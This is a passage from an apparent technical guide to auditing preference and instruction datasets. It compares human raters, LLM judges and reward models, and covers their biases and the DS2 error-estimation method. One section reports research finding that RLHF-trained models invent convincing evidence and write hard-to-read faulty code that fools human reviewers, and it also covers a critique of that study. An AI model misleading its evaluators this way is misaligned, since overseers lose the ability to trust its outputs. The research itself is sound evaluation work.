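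| Ratings and rankings compared | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| One gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

When ratings and rankings both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time. The usual figure of about 60% disagreement also includes cases where one method produced a tie and the other a slight preference. GPT-3.5 was similarly inconsistent, with matching verdicts in 42% of cases.

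It is also unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the format. Ratings and rankings match 63.1% of the time when a tie in one and a choice in the other counts as half a match, the same scoring used for the human agreement figure of 62.7%. The two comparisons aren't identical, but switching from ratings to rankings seems to cause about as much disagreement as asking a different person to rank the same answers.

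HelpSteer2-Preference supports that reading. The same annotators rated both answers and then chose between them, and the strength of their preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in ratings. That figure was calculated after filtering, which inflates it. The ratings did lose some detail, because annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

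Whether people rate answers or choose between them can still change an evaluation's conclusion. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people chose between answers, the rankings model's picks improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings model's by 5.3. When people rated the answers, the gains were 4.3 points for the rankings model and 5 for the ratings model. An auditor who rechecks labels should therefore use the format that produced them, and shouldn't count it as an error when one format gives a tie and the other a preference.

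### Confident answers hide errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious, and crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers. The authors then carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

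| Tone | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the authors' rates are right, the crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the faulty answers in the cautious group, 21% in the ordinary group and 9% in the assertive group. These limits assume that every flag was correct. The authors' percentages suggest that they checked only 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the exact figures are uncertain, and they acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But for ordinary and assertive answers, the gap between the authors and the crowdworkers is too large to be due to chance.

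Limited time probably explains much of it. The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 a pair at a median of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

In the study's first experiment, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was a respectable 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that corrects for chance. But people who all skip the fact-checking will also agree with one another. Missed errors also make a clean sample less reassuring. If readers catch only a fifth of factual errors, 200 records with no flags put the flaw rate below about 7%, rather than the 1.5% that would apply if they caught every error.

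One fault can also affect how a reviewer rates a record on unrelated criteria. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly rated these lower for relevance, but also judged them less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither depends on the prompt. A reviewer who checks a record for several defects at once may make the same mistake.

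### Answers trained to please

Reviewers may do even worse when training has rewarded answers for sounding right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long passages, with 3 minutes for each answer, and 10 computing students judged programs, with 10 minutes for each program. The researchers compared verdicts on models before and after RLHF, using questions that both versions got wrong.

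| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, reviewers' sensitivity to wrong answers fell from 59% to 35% after RLHF, while the models barely improved at the tasks. Reduced effort doesn't explain the drop, because reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after RLHF. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the reviewers' own tests. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples could be fooled in the same way.

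In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and heavily criticised the set-up. On the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The original study's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either, but the paper doesn't mention this.

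Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't seem to fully explain the original result. They didn't rerun the other reading experiment or the programming one, or repeat the human study.

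The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't change what happened when people read the answers. For an audit, a persuasive wrong answer is just as much of a problem if it came from a badly configured training run. We still don't know how common such answers are in alignment data, or how much reviewers would benefit from more time. Three minutes was a harsh test, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read.

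### Mistakes and differences of taste

Two careful reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake, for example when one prefers a brief answer and the other a detailed one. Treating disagreement as a sign of error, as the discussion so far has done, is reasonable for questions of fact, such as whether a date is correct. Wang and colleagues chose their cut-off for filtering HelpSteer2's ratings partly because some differences reflect individual preference.

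A 3–2 vote among reviewers may mean that two answers are close or that users want different things, and a single chosen label hides this. Huang and colleagues object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is and which answer is better, repeating the two steps until the estimates stop changing. It raised the share of ties from 12% to 29% in the MultiPref dataset and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, so many labels that looked decisive may have rested on narrow majorities.

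The method assumes that each pair has one true preference, so someone with unusual but stable taste would get a low reliability score, as would someone who clicks at random. The average scores, therefore, reflect both carelessness and differences in taste. They were 0.646 for MultiPref and 0.617 for HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 0.33. The HelpSteer2 score is also less certain because the data don't identify individual annotators, and the researchers had to use the position of each annotation as a stand-in.

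One way to tell differences in taste from errors is to show reviewers the opposing verdict after they have given their own. The MT-Bench paper did this with GPT-4's verdicts when people had chosen differently. People found GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. In roughly 41% of cases, then, they seem to have accepted that the other answer was a sensible choice and still preferred theirs, which looks much more like taste than error. The 34% are harder to interpret, because people may have noticed a real mistake or simply deferred to GPT-4. Because of this risk of deference, reviewers should record their own verdict before seeing a judge's.

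Short written reasons also help, and annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had to explain every choice in one or two sentences. If the reasons conflict on a fact, someone can look it up. If they conflict on priorities, the auditor can check whether the guidelines settle the matter, and otherwise record the pair as disputed. Keeping each annotator's vote also helps. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sampled four training sets of 2,000 comparisons according to how much annotators agreed, which would have been impossible with only the majority labels.

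What counts as a flaw can matter as much as sample size. In the first section's example, two raters each flagged 10 of 100 records but shared only 5 flags. The flaw rate is 5% if both raters must flag a record and 15% if one flag is enough. Discussing the 10 disputed records would narrow that range.

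## Tests of LLM judges and reward models as graders

An LLM judge may give different yes/no verdicts on the same record from one run to the next. When it does, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so poor repeatability limits how accurate a judge can be. Repeatability is also the easiest property to test, because the test requires no human labels.

### Repeating the same judgment

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, ran this test on the Tulu 3 preference mixture. They drew 5,000 prompts and had 12 judges score the chosen and rejected answers ten times each, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7. They counted how often a judge's scores for an answer matched the score it gave that answer most often. The steadiest judges, such as Qwen2.5 70B, matched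 it 70–80% of the time, and the least steady only 40–50%. Two new runs would agree with each other even less often, between 56% and 75% of the time for a judge that matches its most common score 75% of the time.

The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Chosen answers often scored above 8 out of 10, and Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected answers between 7 and 8 on average. The table below, calculated from the study's agreement figures, compares two judges' scores with the dataset's labels.

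| Judge | Scale | Chosen scored higher | Tie | Rejected scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale removed many ties for both judges. For Llama 70B, most of the former ties went the way of the label, but for InternLM they split almost evenly, as if the judge had tossed a coin. (The labels came mostly from another model's ratings, so the table shows agreement between models, not accuracy.)

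Girrbach and colleagues suggest averaging the scores a judge could give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling a single score. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7, its rating becomes 7.6. The method gives the same result every time, rarely produces ties, and raised average accuracy by up to 5 percentage points across their benchmarks. However, many commercial providers don't expose these probabilities.

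Setting the temperature to 0 is the more common remedy. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) did this with 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested 16 of them for repeatability. Average test–retest reliability (where 1 means identical verdicts) was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer is objectively correct.

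LLM judges are also inconsistent when choosing between two answers of similar quality. For *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 closely matched pairs 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. The rate varied widely between questions, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but more than 20% on 28% of questions. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of these differences probably come from position rather than chance. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run majority. Adding runs makes the verdict more stable but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

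Verdicts that change between runs tend to be on borderline answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, a specialised grading model, five times on student chemistry answers. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and for all of these, Jev's average probability that the answer met the criterion was between 40% and 60%. An auditor can therefore run a grader several times and use the changed verdicts to find borderline records that people should read.

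Randomness in a judge's scores matters less for estimating a whole dataset's flaw rate than for filtering individual records. Random errors mostly cancel out in the estimate, but each one can make a filter keep or delete the wrong record. When *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, used GPT-4o Mini to score 200 items per task ten times, the confidence intervals for average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

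### Position, padding and layout

Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out. An auditor can look for them by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges into choosing the answer that follows the instruction less well. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and 12–15% of verdicts from four MiniMax models. The paper's measure of sensitivity to adding a fixed string of harmless padding fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. More accurate judges were much less sensitive to position (correlation −0.96), though this result is based on only eight models and one benchmark.

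Yeh and Li randomised the order of the answers, which is the usual precaution. This stops position from favouring chosen answers across the dataset, but position can still make individual labels wrong. Running each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgements and shows which records are affected.

Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate differed from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time. Qwen had this bias despite a near-perfect test–retest reliability of 0.992. A judge with a small difference can still be affected by order, because changes in favour of the first answer cancel out changes in favour of the second.

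The same study seems to contradict Yang and colleagues on length. It found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict for all 21 judges. But longer answers are often better, in which case a fair judge would show a positive correlation, so a correlation of zero doesn't prove that the judge ignores length. Padding is a more direct test because it changes the length without changing the useful content. Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from a single set of instructions, and Yang and colleagues used only one padding string. Recent judges seem less biased toward length than older ones, but an auditor would be wise to pad a few dozen answers and check whether the verdicts change.

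An answer's layout, even its blank lines, can affect the score an LLM judge gives it. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the spacing and indentation of answers but not the words. On two of the three benchmarks tested this way, the four judges did worst on layout changes, and paraphrasing generally affected them less. The judges were more consistent when giving yes/no verdicts on harmful content than when scoring essays from 1 to 6. However, each test used only ten items. The lowest paraphrase result, 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the essays, has a 95% interval of about 17% to 69%.

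### What a newer judge improves

Newer or larger models are not always better judges. Yang and colleagues compared four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, and found no statistically significant improvement from one release to the next on any of four datasets. Among the Qwen3 models, increasing the size from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, but further increases brought no reliable gain. On PandaLM, another benchmark of human choices, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest one (76.9% against 77.9%).

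Norman and colleagues' results suggest one reason. Progress depends heavily on what the benchmark measures, as a selection of their judges shows.

| Judge | Released | Kappa on MT-Bench (human preference) | Kappa on JudgeBench (correctness) | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
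| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly at recognising correct answers, but their agreement with human preferences barely changed and their position bias grew. MT-Bench may leave little room for higher agreement. With ties excluded, the 21 judges matched human choices 79–85% of the time, while the human labellers agreed with one another 81% of the time. If the labels are noisy, even a better judge can't match them much more often than that.

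Chance agreement can't fully explain why the kappas on MT-Bench are 34 to 41 points below those percentages, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If three verdicts are equally likely, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.48. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentages exclude ties and kappa includes them.

An auditor who switches judges should measure the new judge's error rates, even if it is a newer version of the old one. A provider can also change the model behind a name without notice. To catch this, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end of data collection.

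### Where judges match people

An auditor has to compare a judge's verdicts with something outside the judge to find out whether they are right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges with nine people on 300 answers. Each judge scored every answer three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same score each time for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human rating were only 0.275 and 0.340, so the more consistent judge was less accurate. Noise in the human ratings can't explain these low correlations, because the average correlation between two people was 0.967. But both judges are weak by current standards, and stronger ones would probably do better. The answers also came from GPT-2, a far weaker model than those that write today's alignment data.

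*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels, and tested 11 models on it. GPT-4o did best overall, but its results varied greatly. Where available, the human comparison in the table shows how well one person's labels match the pooled labels of several people.

| What the judge assessed | GPT-4o | One person | Measure |
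|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, ordinary answers | 0.84 | | Kappa |
| Instruction following, misleading answers | 0.58 | | Kappa |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.72 | 0.74 | Kappa |
| Steps in maths solutions | 0.82 | | Rank correlation |
| Quality of generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 | Rank correlation |
| Toxicity in chats | 0.49 | | Kappa |
| Safety of medical answers | 0.01 | | Kappa |
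| Safety of chatbot conversations | −0.24 | 0.27 | Kappa |

All six models in the main comparison had a negative kappa on the safety dataset. Some models refused to judge sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing verdicts with random ones, but that would pull kappa toward zero rather than below it. The models may have applied a different idea of safety from the human raters, who also agreed only weakly with one another. An auditor who wants to check refusal data or a set like the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH shouldn't assume that a judge shares the dataset's definition of harm.

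Two other patterns matter for alignment data. On graded tasks, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. They also agreed more with people about text that people had written than about text from models, and models write most alignment data. (Part of this may be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text.)

Newer models strengthen the case for judges, especially on questions with a right answer. In Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 95.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.4%, even with Gemini's built-in reasoning turned off. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.1 reached 90.0% on LLMBar despite the benchmark's misleading answers. On a set of technical questions, the best judge's kappa with human labels was 0.620, compared with 0.562 for people. But people did better on PandaLM, reaching 0.920 compared with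 0.753 for the best judge.

There is therefore a good case for using LLM judges to grade maths and other tasks with objectively right answers, to grade responses to straightforward instructions, and to check summaries against their sources. On general preferences, a strong judge is about as useful as one more human opinion. However, the benchmarks are public, so some judges may have been trained on the test items. Their accuracy on an unpublished dataset could be lower.

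### Why one overall correlation misleads

Developers often justify a judge with a single correlation between its scores and reference scores. This can be high even if the judge gets every comparison wrong. Suppose two prompts have two answers each:

| | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy prompt, answer B | 8 | 9 |
| Hard prompt, answer A | 3 | 2 |
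| Hard prompt, answer B | 2 | 3 |

The overall correlation is 0.95 because the judge correctly scores answers to the easy prompt higher than answers to the hard one. But for both prompts, it scores the worse answer higher than the better one. In preference data, where the label compares answers to the same prompt, this judge would flag every correct label.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a milder version of this problem in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The overall correlation between its scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, to compare only answers to the same prompt, lowered the correlation to 0.27. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores came from differences between prompts.

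Landesberg also measured how useful the scores were for picking the best of the four answers. Choosing at random counts as 0% and always choosing the best answer as 100%, and on this scale the judge managed 21%. One reason is that it used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. (Landesberg took the reference scores as given from an earlier project, so the results show agreement with those scores and not necessarily with people.)

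Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the loss. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg compared this with scoring each answer separately:

| Method | Ties | Agreement when neither was tied | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

In Yagubyan's study, judges often chose a winner when their own scores for the two answers barely differed, which Yagubyan takes as a sign that forced choices can exaggerate differences in quality or even create false ones. But when Landesberg's judge gave two answers equal scores and the reference scores differed, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so the judge can often detect a difference that its scores don't show. Its accuracy was 66% on close pairs and 94% on pairs with a large difference.

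The advantage of direct comparison may not extend to larger sets of answers. When Landesberg had judges compare all four answers with one another under a strict budget, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately. But it still looks better for an ordinary preference record with two answers, provided that the auditor runs the comparison in both orders.

Including obviously bad answers makes any judge look better. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. An auditor should therefore test a judge on pairs about as close as those in the dataset. A stronger judge also helps. Of five other judges that Landesberg tested on 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.23. For all five, the overall correlation was higher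 than the correlation within prompts.

Instruction data have only one answer per prompt, so an auditor has to compare scores across prompts. If those scores mostly reflect the prompt, a filter that keeps the highest-scoring records could select easy prompts rather than good answers. An auditor can check for this by generating a second answer to some of the prompts and seeing whether the judge can tell the better one from the worse.

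### How accurate reward models are

Reward models are designed to compare answers to the same prompt, so benchmarks usually measure how often they rank the better answer first. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), does this with 1,865 prompts. In most of its domains, a model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would get 25%. It can also test LLM judges, so the leading reward model can be compared with a strong judge from the same period.

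| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several correct answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The reward model has only 8 billion parameters and takes little compute to run, yet it beats the judge on average. It still had the highest score of the conventional reward models listed in *Skill-RM* (June 2026). But current judges may well have overtaken it at recognising correct answers. *Skill-RM* gives it 80.0% on JudgeBench, while Norman and colleagues' best judge scored 96%, though the two studies may have used different parts of the benchmark.

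An auditor can't treat the 84.1 as the share of preference labels that the reward model would get right. On precise instructions, for example, it failed on 33.7% of the sets. In each failure, one to three bad answers outscored the good one, so the model misranked between 11% and 34% of the individual pairs. Even at 11%, if 5% of a dataset's labels were swapped and the model erred equally often on correct and swapped labels, only about 3 in 10 of the labels it flagged would be wrong.

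Some of the benchmark's labels also come from models. For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two LLM judges agreed on whether it was accurate, and then people checked some examples. If a reward model made the same errors as those judges, the benchmark would score those errors as correct.

A high average score also doesn't guarantee that a model suits a particular audit. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual preferences, even the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every domain. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes a similar point about social bias. It also notes that two of its five reward models share a training-data lineage. Their votes may therefore not be independent.

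### Length and style in reward scores

Reward models can learn to reward length itself because people often choose the longer answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines length along with other features of style, including bold text, exclamation marks and the number of paragraphs.

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh quality. On its easy questions, style favours the correct answer, and on its hard ones, it favours the wrong answer, so a model that judges only style would do very badly on the hard set. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the results for many reward models, including these:

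| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model was right less often than a coin toss on the hard questions. It could flag many correct labels as wrong in a dataset where people had sensibly chosen short, plain answers. The newest models do far better, but Qwen3-0.6B scores below the models in the last two rows, so coming from a recent series doesn't guarantee a good score.

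Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can introduce other errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found some form of length bias in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers, while models trained on data curated to remove that preference sometimes favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

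Auditors can build a test from their own data instead of relying on a published figure. *BiasReducer* (2026) took human votes from Chatbot Arena and kept pairs where one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that does badly on such pairs is probably judging by style. The test also needs pairs where people preferred the longer answer, because otherwise a model that always picks the shorter one would get a perfect score.

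### When both answers are bad

A reward gap can't show that both answers are bad. Setting a minimum score for chosen answers won't reliably fix this, because a Bradley–Terry model's raw scores aren't comparable across prompts.

One part of *RewardBench 2* tests reward models on prompts with several correct answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score higher than any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the two right ones. Passing therefore requires more than ranking the answers correctly. But Malik and colleagues always include a correct answer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise when every answer is wrong.

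A judge can at least be asked whether each answer is acceptable, but judges are often too generous. The average scores of 7 to 8 for rejected answers suggest this, though they don't prove it alone, since a rejected answer may be perfectly good. Tiwari provides more direct evidence. Llama-3-8B scored GPT-2's answers 23 points higher than people did on a 100-point scale, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them nearly 10 points higher. Before trusting a judge to find pairs with two bad answers, an auditor should have people identify some of these pairs and check how many the judge finds.

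### Estimating errors without true labels

All the tests of accuracy so far need human labels or questions with known answers. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, propose a way to estimate a judge's errors without either. Their method, DS2, compares the judge's scores for similar records. If two records have the same true quality but get different scores, at least one score must be wrong. DS2 uses the pattern of these disagreements to estimate the judge's errors.

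DS2 converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and finds each record's nearest neighbours. It then estimates a transition matrix, a table of the probability that the judge gives score *j* to a record whose true score is *i*. A perfect judge's matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

The method uses scores from 0 to 5, but a yes/no version is easier to follow. Let p be the true flaw rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. Take the judge from the statistics section, with a flaw rate of 16%, a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The auditor doesn't know these numbers but can count how often the judge flags one record, two neighbours or three neighbours:

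- one record flagged: p·s + (1 − p)·f = 18%
- two neighbours both flagged: p·s² + (1 − p)·f² = 6.6%
- three neighbours all flagged: p·s³ + (1 − p)·f³ = 3.54%

Three equations are enough to find the three unknowns, and solving them gives back 16%, 0.60 and 0.10. (There is also a mirror-image solution with a flaw rate of 84%, which the auditor can rule out by assuming that the judge flags flawed records more often than sound ones.)

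Pang and colleagues applied DS2, a method that estimates scoring errors, to three judges' scores for 300,000 instruction records. GPT-4o-mini's estimated errors were mostly off by one point. Mistral-7B was much less reliable, with an estimated 48% chance of giving a 1 to a record that deserved a 3. The method also flagged clear mistakes, including a top score from GPT-4 for an answer saying Donald Trump had not been shot in 2024.

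These estimates depend on neighbours having the same true score. That is doubtful for factual errors, because a correct answer and a subtly wrong one can use almost the same words. When neighbours differ in quality, DS2 attributes the difference to the judge and overstates the judge's errors.

DS2 also assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on a record's true score, not on its content. The position and length tests give good reason to doubt this, since judges make predictable mistakes on particular kinds of text. If a judge makes the same mistake on all three neighbours, DS2 counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. In the extreme case, where neighbours always get the same verdict, all three equations are set equal to 18%. The solution is then a sensitivity of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0 and a flaw rate of 18%, so the judge appears perfect however many mistakes it makes.

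Pang and colleagues report that a model trained on 10,000 records selected with DS2 outperformed one trained on all 300,000. This result supports the selection method, but it doesn't validate the estimated error rates, partly because DS2 also selects for diversity. To check the rates, people could read a random sample of neighbouring records and count how often the neighbours differ in quality and how often the judge is wrong about both.

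## Audits of released datasets by more than one method

Released datasets, unlike benchmarks, have no answer key, but auditors can still run two checks on the same records and have people examine the records where the checks disagree. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic-HH in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Eight reward models voted on every pair, and three people relabelled 160 of the pairs. The first of the paper's two versions gives more of the figures.

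### Eight reward models and three readers

In 7.11% of pairs, none of the eight models scored the human-chosen answer higher. One to three did in another 18.66%, and at least four did in the remaining 74.23%, which the researchers split into two groups (37.16% and 37.07% of all pairs).

The unanimous opposition can't be bad luck. If each model wrongly disputed a quarter of correct labels, independently of the others, all eight would dispute the same correct label about once in 65,000 pairs. In fact, they disputed one label in 14. Either many of those labels are wrong or the models make the same mistakes. (At least five of the eight had trained on Anthropic-HH, which should have made them more likely to back its labels.)

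Both explanations seem partly right, based on the human check. The three reviewers could rate one answer as better, both as good or both as bad. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, similar to the agreement among MT-Bench's labellers when ties count. They found the rejected answer better in 25% of the pairs and both answers bad in another 25%.

When all eight reward models disagreed with a label, 64% of the contradictions that people confirmed were plain labelling mistakes. The percentages for this group fit 33 confirmed contradictions among 40 pairs, which would mean 21 plain mistakes. So only about half of the labels in this group were plainly wrong (95% interval: 38% to 67%). An auditor who swapped the labels on all of the group's roughly 12,000 pairs would correct about 6,000 plain mistakes, but would have much less reason to change the rest.

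Collecting the votes takes little compute. Seven of the models each scored the dataset in less than five hours on one graphics processor, and the largest took 20 hours on a more powerful one.

### Correcting for equal quotas

The published version describes the 160 pairs as a random sample, but according to the first version, the researchers took 40 pairs from each of the four groups. Pairs with no support from the reward models therefore make up 25% of the sample but only 7.11% of the dataset. If mistakes are more common in that group, the sample exaggerates how common they are overall.

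Weighting each group by its share of the dataset corrects this, as with any stratified sample. The paper's text reports the overall 25% but not the rate in each group, so the table uses invented rates that give the same total of 40 pairs.

| Reward models backing the label | Share of dataset | Rejected answer better (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.11% | 22 of 40 |
| One to three | 18.66% | 12 of 40 |
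| Four or more, less support | 37.16% | 4 of 40 |
| Four or more, more support | 37.07% | 2 of 40 |
| Unweighted total | | 25% |
| Weighted total | | 15.1% |

The real figures suggest that roughly 21 to 33 of the 40 pairs where people preferred the rejected answer should be in the group where no reward model backs the label. It also seems safe to assume that mistakes don't become more common as more reward models back the label.

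- The weighted rate is highest if 21 of the 40 pairs are in the unsupported group and the other 19 are spread evenly over the remaining groups. That gives 18.4%.
- It is lowest if 33 are in the unsupported group and the other seven are in the group with one to three votes. That gives 9.1%.

People would therefore prefer the rejected answer in roughly 9% to 18% of Anthropic-HH, not 25%. The rates in the table also have a sampling error of about 5 points either way, mostly from the two best-supported groups, which hold three quarters of the dataset but supplied only half of the sample. The evidence is firmer for the unsupported group alone, where 21 of 40 pairs were plain mistakes, equivalent to about 3.7% of the whole dataset.

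The other 25%, the share of pairs with two bad answers, could be too high or too low. Reward models compare answers, so there is no strong reason to expect such pairs mainly where the models disagree with the label. The 25% is right if these pairs are equally common in all four groups. Otherwise, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

Equal quotas were a reasonable way to learn why labels go wrong, which was the researchers' main purpose. A random sample of 160 would have included only about 11 pairs with no support, too few to say much about them. But because the sample used equal quotas, the pooled 25% is not a sound estimate of the dataset's error rate.

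The corrected range is still lower than the figure from the earlier comparison by Bai and colleagues, who disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 37% of pairs, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who has to choose between two almost equal answers will often differ from the label by chance. The Wisconsin reviewers could set such pairs aside as equally good or equally bad.

### Six sources of unreliable labels

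Yeh and colleagues sorted the problems they found into six types. The percentages below cover only the pairs on which the three reviewers had low agreement and the pairs where they agreed that both answers were bad.

| Source | Example from Anthropic-HH | Reviewers disagreed | Both answers bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling mistake | A request for more date ideas | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question with little context | What to do in San Diego: Legoland and the zoo, or shopping and craft beer | 28% | 0% |
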